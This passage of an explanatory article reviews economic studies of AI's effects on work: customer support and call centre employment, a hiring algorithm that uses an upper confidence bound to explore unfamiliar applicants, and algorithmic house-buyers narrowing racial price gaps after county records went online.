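The authors call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. In the full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

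Evidence from customer support is mixed. In a survey of 275 heads of customer service by Gartner, a research and advisory company, 21% said they had cut agents because of AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*). Those organisations had cut an average of 16.7% of their staff over 18 months. If the others made no such cuts, the average across all the organisations, counting each equally, is about 3.5%. Hiring freezes were much more common, at 45%, and 7% had already rehired people after earlier cuts. A few companies have made much larger cuts. According to CX Dive, Salesforce reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and its chief executive credited AI agents.

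Call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but this does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, where most of the study's agents worked, the outsourcing industry was still growing in August 2026, according to Sellers' *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). Both can be true if companies are moving the remaining work to cheaper countries. But Revelio's figures also show call centres stalling or shrinking in middle-income countries as a group, while other office work there keeps growing.

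## Algorithms that choose job applicants and houses

Raymond's other two main studies are about algorithms that predict things like whether a firm will hire an applicant or what a house is worth. The hiring study examines how an algorithm's design affects who gets an interview, and the housing study examines what happens to a whole market when a few buyers start using algorithms.

### Why hiring models favour familiar applicants

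For *Hiring as Exploration*, Li and colleagues used records of 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, which a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters turned down 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and the company hired about one in ten of the people it interviewed. Each interview took skilled employees away from other work. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires.

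Most commercial hiring algorithms seem to use supervised learning, which trains a model on past cases with known outcomes. Li and colleagues trained such a model on the people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, to predict whether the firm would hire a new applicant after an interview. Given one interviewee the firm had hired and one it had not, the model ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time.

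A model like this gives high scores to people who resemble those who did well before. Someone with an unusual background may be just as good, but the firm has interviewed few such people, so the model has little evidence of their strengths. If it ranks them low, the firm doesn't interview them and gets no new evidence. Li and colleagues retrained their model after every 100 applicants, but this didn't solve the problem, because it still learned only about the kinds of people it had chosen.

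### The upper confidence bound rule

The alternative is exploration, which means choosing an uncertain option partly for what the result will teach. Li and colleagues' second algorithm does this with an upper confidence bound rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted chance of a hire:

score(*x*) = *p*(*x*) + *α* *B*(*x*)

Here *x* stands for the applicant's characteristics, *p*(*x*) is the predicted chance that the firm would hire someone like that, and *B*(*x*) measures uncertainty. The weight *α* is 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval, so the score is an optimistic estimate of how good the applicant might be. The formula for the uncertainty is:

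*B*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *x̄*)′ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)]

The term *x̄* is the average of the characteristics, and *V* adds up how much past interviewees differed from it. The bonus is therefore large for people with rare characteristics and shrinks as the firm interviews more people like them.

Suppose the only characteristic is whether someone studied theatre, and that 100 of 2,500 past interviewees (4%) did. In this simple case, *V* is 2,500 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 96. Carla, who did not study theatre, has a predicted chance of 0.20. David, who did, has a predicted chance of 0.12. Their scores are:

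Carla: 0.20 + 1.96 × 0.04 ÷ √96 ≈ 0.21

David: 0.12 + 1.96 × 0.96 ÷ √96 ≈ 0.31

A supervised model would pick Carla, but the bonus puts David ahead. If the firm interviews 300 more theatre graduates and still hires 12% of them, David's bonus falls from 0.19 to 0.09, and Carla moves just ahead again, with a score of 0.215 to his 0.211. If the theatre graduates had done better than expected, David's predicted chance would have risen, which could have kept him ahead.

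### Who would get an interview

Li and colleagues ran both algorithms on the applicants from January 2018 to April 2019 and had each select as many people as the recruiters had chosen.

| Who chooses | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic | Interviewees who are women | Interviewees the firm hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
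| Model with exploration | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters on estimated hires, but they had opposite effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. With exploration, these applicants' share of interviewees was almost twice their share of the applicant pool. The Asian share fell from 57% to 43%, while the White share hardly changed.

Both algorithms used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which could break discrimination law. When Li and colleagues removed these inputs from the exploring algorithm, 14% of the applicants it chose were Black or Hispanic, still a larger share than the recruiters chose. The Asian share rose to 63% and the White share fell to 23%. Many applicants in this pool are Asian, so including race and ethnicity had lowered Asian applicants' bonus. Without these inputs, their less common degrees and jobs counted for more.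 The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. For a firm that cannot lawfully use race, 14% is probably a more realistic estimate of the Black or Hispanic share than 24.3%.

They also tried a supervised model with a quota that matched the applicant pool. Only about 10% of its choices would have been hires. Li and colleagues think this is because applications arrive continuously, and a quota for every 100 applicants forces the firm to pick from a group even when none of the group's candidates in that batch are strong. A quota over a longer period might do better.

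### Estimating outcomes for people the firm never interviewed

The 32% and 27% figures are estimates because the firm never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

They began with the applicants the firm had interviewed, whose outcomes they knew. They ranked these people by each algorithm's score and by a model of the recruiters' preferences. The firm hired 17% of those whom only the exploring algorithm ranked in the top half, compared with 6% of those whom only the recruiter model ranked there. This is direct evidence, but it leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected. Recruiters might be good at spotting hopeless applicants even if they are bad at ranking the rest.

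To cover the full applicant pool, the researchers gave more weight to interviewees whose profiles recruiters usually rejected. If recruiters interviewed one in ten people with a certain profile, each of those interviewees counted ten times, to represent the nine who weren't interviewed as well. The figures in the table come from this method. It assumes that when recruiters chose among people with the same recorded profile, they had no other information about who was better. This is plausible because recruiters never met applicants and saw mostly standardised forms, but they did see some details missing from the data, such as which university someone had attended.

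The firm assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others, so Li and colleagues could test this assumption. If screeners could spot quality that the data missed, applicants who passed a strict screener should have done better in interviews than those who passed a lenient one, but they did no better.

Random assignment also identifies borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient screener. Among them, the firm hired an estimated 8.5% of those with above-median scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% of those with lower scores. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table and, given the standard errors, could easily be due to chance. The comparison tests a different policy, since it splits borderline applicants into halves instead of picking the best few per cent of everyone. Still, the estimate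 that needs the fewest assumptions gives only weak support for a large gain.

### Limits of a test on past data

No one has used the exploring algorithm to choose real interviewees. In this test, it could learn only from people it chose whom the firm had also interviewed. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from five. Its uncertainty therefore fell more slowly than it would have in real use, and it gave bonuses for longer. This may have helped keep the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees high throughout the test.

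Neither algorithm showed clear signs of learning over the 16 months, so the main argument for exploration, that it finds better people in the long run, depends on theory and simulations. In one simulation, Li and colleagues gradually raised the quality of Black applicants until the firm would have hired all of them. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the supervised one. When they lowered a minority group's quality instead, the exploring algorithm sharply cut that group's interviews, which a fixed quota would not do.

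The algorithms were also designed to pick applicants who would be hired, rather than those who would perform well afterwards. If interviewers are biased, an algorithm that predicts their decisions will learn the bias. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings. In the small samples available, people whom recruiters preferred were less likely to get a top rating, and people with higher scores from the exploring algorithm were more likely to be promoted. These results don't suggest that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired in order to find better workers, but the samples are too small to be sure.

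Exploration in hiring seems not to have been tested in the field yet, but recent experiments have tested other uses of AI. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment with 34,493 applicants for a junior software job, of whom 25,536 entered a process that included an AI interview. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied online interviews and AI assessment with more than 3,000 applicants.

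In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) let an algorithm overrule experienced résumé screeners in randomly chosen cases. The algorithm's candidates did better on nearly every measure of productivity. This supports the claim that algorithms can choose better than recruiters, but the experiment didn't test the bonus for uncertainty. AI interviews could make exploration easier by reducing the time employees spend trying out unfamiliar applicants.

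### Digital records and algorithmic house-buyers

A firm that finds good applicants whom others overlook may lose that advantage if other firms adopt similar algorithms and compete for the same people. Li and colleagues could not measure this because they had data from only one firm. In *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, Raymond studies such market-level effects in housing, meaning changes in prices or in who gets what across the whole market.

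US counties record house sales and, for tax purposes, details such as a house's size and number of bedrooms. Counties in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee moved these records from paper to online databases at different times, which made it much cheaper to train an algorithm to value houses there. The timing depended on getting legal approval, setting up software and scanning thousands of documents. Raymond collected the dates for 400 counties by interviewing officials and checking old copies of county websites. Within each state, a county's population, income and housing were weak predictors of whether it digitized early, so counties that had not yet digitized are a reasonable comparison group for difference-in-differences.

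Data from other counties were a poor substitute for local data. When Raymond trained models on one county's sales, their average error was about $20,000 in that county and nearly $80,000 in another.

Her data cover 6.7 million sales between 2009 and 2021. She identified 35 companies as algorithmic investors because they said they used such tools or employed data scientists to help choose houses. People were still involved in their decisions. At Amherst Residential, for example, software evaluated about 500 new listings a day and gave staff a ranked list each morning. These companies bought almost nothing in a typical county before digitization, but within three years afterward they made about 2% of all purchases and 20% of purchases by investors.

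A booming county might both modernise its records and attract investors. To check for this, Raymond relied on counties having scanned their records in batches, which meant that one house could be in the database while a similar house nearby was not. A local boom should have affected both kinds of house. But after a county's records went online, the chance that an algorithmic investor bought a house rose by 1.2 percentage points for digitised houses and did not rise for houses in the same neighbourhood that were not yet digitised.

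### How the race gap in prices narrowed

Before digitization, houses with Black or Hispanic sellers sold for about 5.8% (roughly $12,000) less than similar houses with White sellers in the same neighbourhood of around 700 households. Afterwards, the gap was 3.2%. Raymond had no record of sellers' races, so she inferred them from names and locations. Two methods gave similar results.

The original gap was smaller when houses were matched more closely. Among houses on the same census block, which has about 30 households, it was 2.9% rather than 5.8%, and it fell to about 1.7%. Part of the 5.8% may therefore come from differences between streets, though not every house could be located precisely enough for the closer comparison. The gap shrank by a similar proportion in both comparisons, 40–45%.

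Algorithmic investors paid about the same for similar houses whatever the seller's race, and they bought about 4% of the houses that minority owners sold. But they made too few purchases to explain the change by themselves. Most of it came from other buyers. Among owner-occupiers, who buy houses to live in, the gap fell from 5.5% to 3.3%. Among investors who relied on human judgement, it fell from 8.9% to 1.9%. Owner-occupiers made about 89% of purchases and human investors about 9%, which gives a rough total:

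0.89 × 2.2 + 0.09 × 7.0 ≈ 2.6 percentage points

This matches the whole fall from 5.8% to 3.2%. Raymond's fuller calculation attributes about 80% of the fall to owner-occupiers.

Competition can explain why buyers without algorithms paid more. Suppose a family is the only serious bidder for a house worth $200,000 and gets it for $188,000. If an algorithmic investor is willing to pay $195,000, the family has to offer more than that. The family still gets the house, and the investor doesn't appear in the records, but the seller receives at least $7,000 more.

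Prices could also spread through comparable sales. Estate agents and appraisers look at what nearby houses sold for, so a high price from one investor can raise the asking price next door. That should help minority owners whether or not their house was in the database. Raymond found that the gap narrowed by nearly half for digitized houses and changed little for the others. This points to competition, though the evidence is indirect because sale records do not show losing bids. For human investors alone, the estimates are too imprecise to separate the two explanations.

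The gap did not change significantly in counties that digitized their records but attracted no algorithmic investors, which suggests that better public information alone did not narrow it. This comparison is weaker than the one between neighbouring houses, because investors chose which counties to enter.

### Whether the investors overpaid

Human buyers can smell damp or hear a noisy road, while an algorithm relies on records. If houses with minority sellers were in worse condition in ways the records missed, human buyers would have been right to pay less for them, and the narrower gap would mean that algorithms were making mistakes.

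Raymond tested this with photographs for 35,000 sales, using an image model to turn each picture into numbers describing the house's appearance. When she accounted for the outside of the house, the race gap in this sample fell from 5.9% to 5.1%. Pictures of the inside made little further difference. Visible condition therefore explains only a small part of the gap. But the photographs came from later Zillow listings, so some may show changes made by a new owner, and they can't show problems such as a bad smell or a failing boiler.

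Resale margins are a better test because they also reflect hidden faults. If the investors had overpaid for houses from minority sellers, they should have made less when they resold them, but Raymond describes the margins as similar. Her estimates are, if anything, slightly higher for houses bought from minority owners, by about one percentage point or less. Only about 28,000 resales were available, and investors may have chosen to sell their better houses. But a second measure, which uses later tax valuations and covers many more purchases, also shows no sign of overpayment. The investors also did not spend noticeably more on improving houses bought from minority owners. Together, these tests make it unlikely that overpayment explains much of the narrower gap.

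### Higher prices and people who do not use algorithms

Average house prices were about 3% higher three years after digitization, or about $6,200 on the average house in the data. The increase benefited owners but meant that buyers had to pay more. Prices rose by about 5% for minority owners and 2% for White owners, so the price gap between the two groups narrowed.

Raymond calculates that the 5% rise equals 38% of the median wealth of Black households, which was $24,100 in 2019. This shows how much a house matters to families with few other assets, but the median includes renters, who gained nothing from higher prices and would now find it harder to buy.

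Human investors bought about as many houses as before, but they shifted towards houses that algorithms valued inaccurately. Their purchases rose by about 25% among houses that had sold for much more than a model predicted. Those houses may have sold for more because of features missing from the records. Prices in that group rose by about 7%, even though algorithmic investors bought almost none of the houses in it.

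Something similar could happen in hiring. Raymond gives the example of a firm whose algorithm finds that philosophy graduates from one university make good data analysts. If other firms follow, every firm that hires those graduates will have to pay them more, whether or not it uses an algorithm. People might also move towards work where good data are scarce, as the human investors did in housing. The effects could be smaller than in housing because people can train for jobs that pay more, whereas the supply of houses is slow to respond.

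This also affects how economists should study AI at work. If Raymond had compared algorithmic investors only with other buyers in the same counties, she would have missed most of the change, because the prices those buyers paid had changed too. The customer support study, which compares agents inside one company, could not detect such effects on workers elsewhere.
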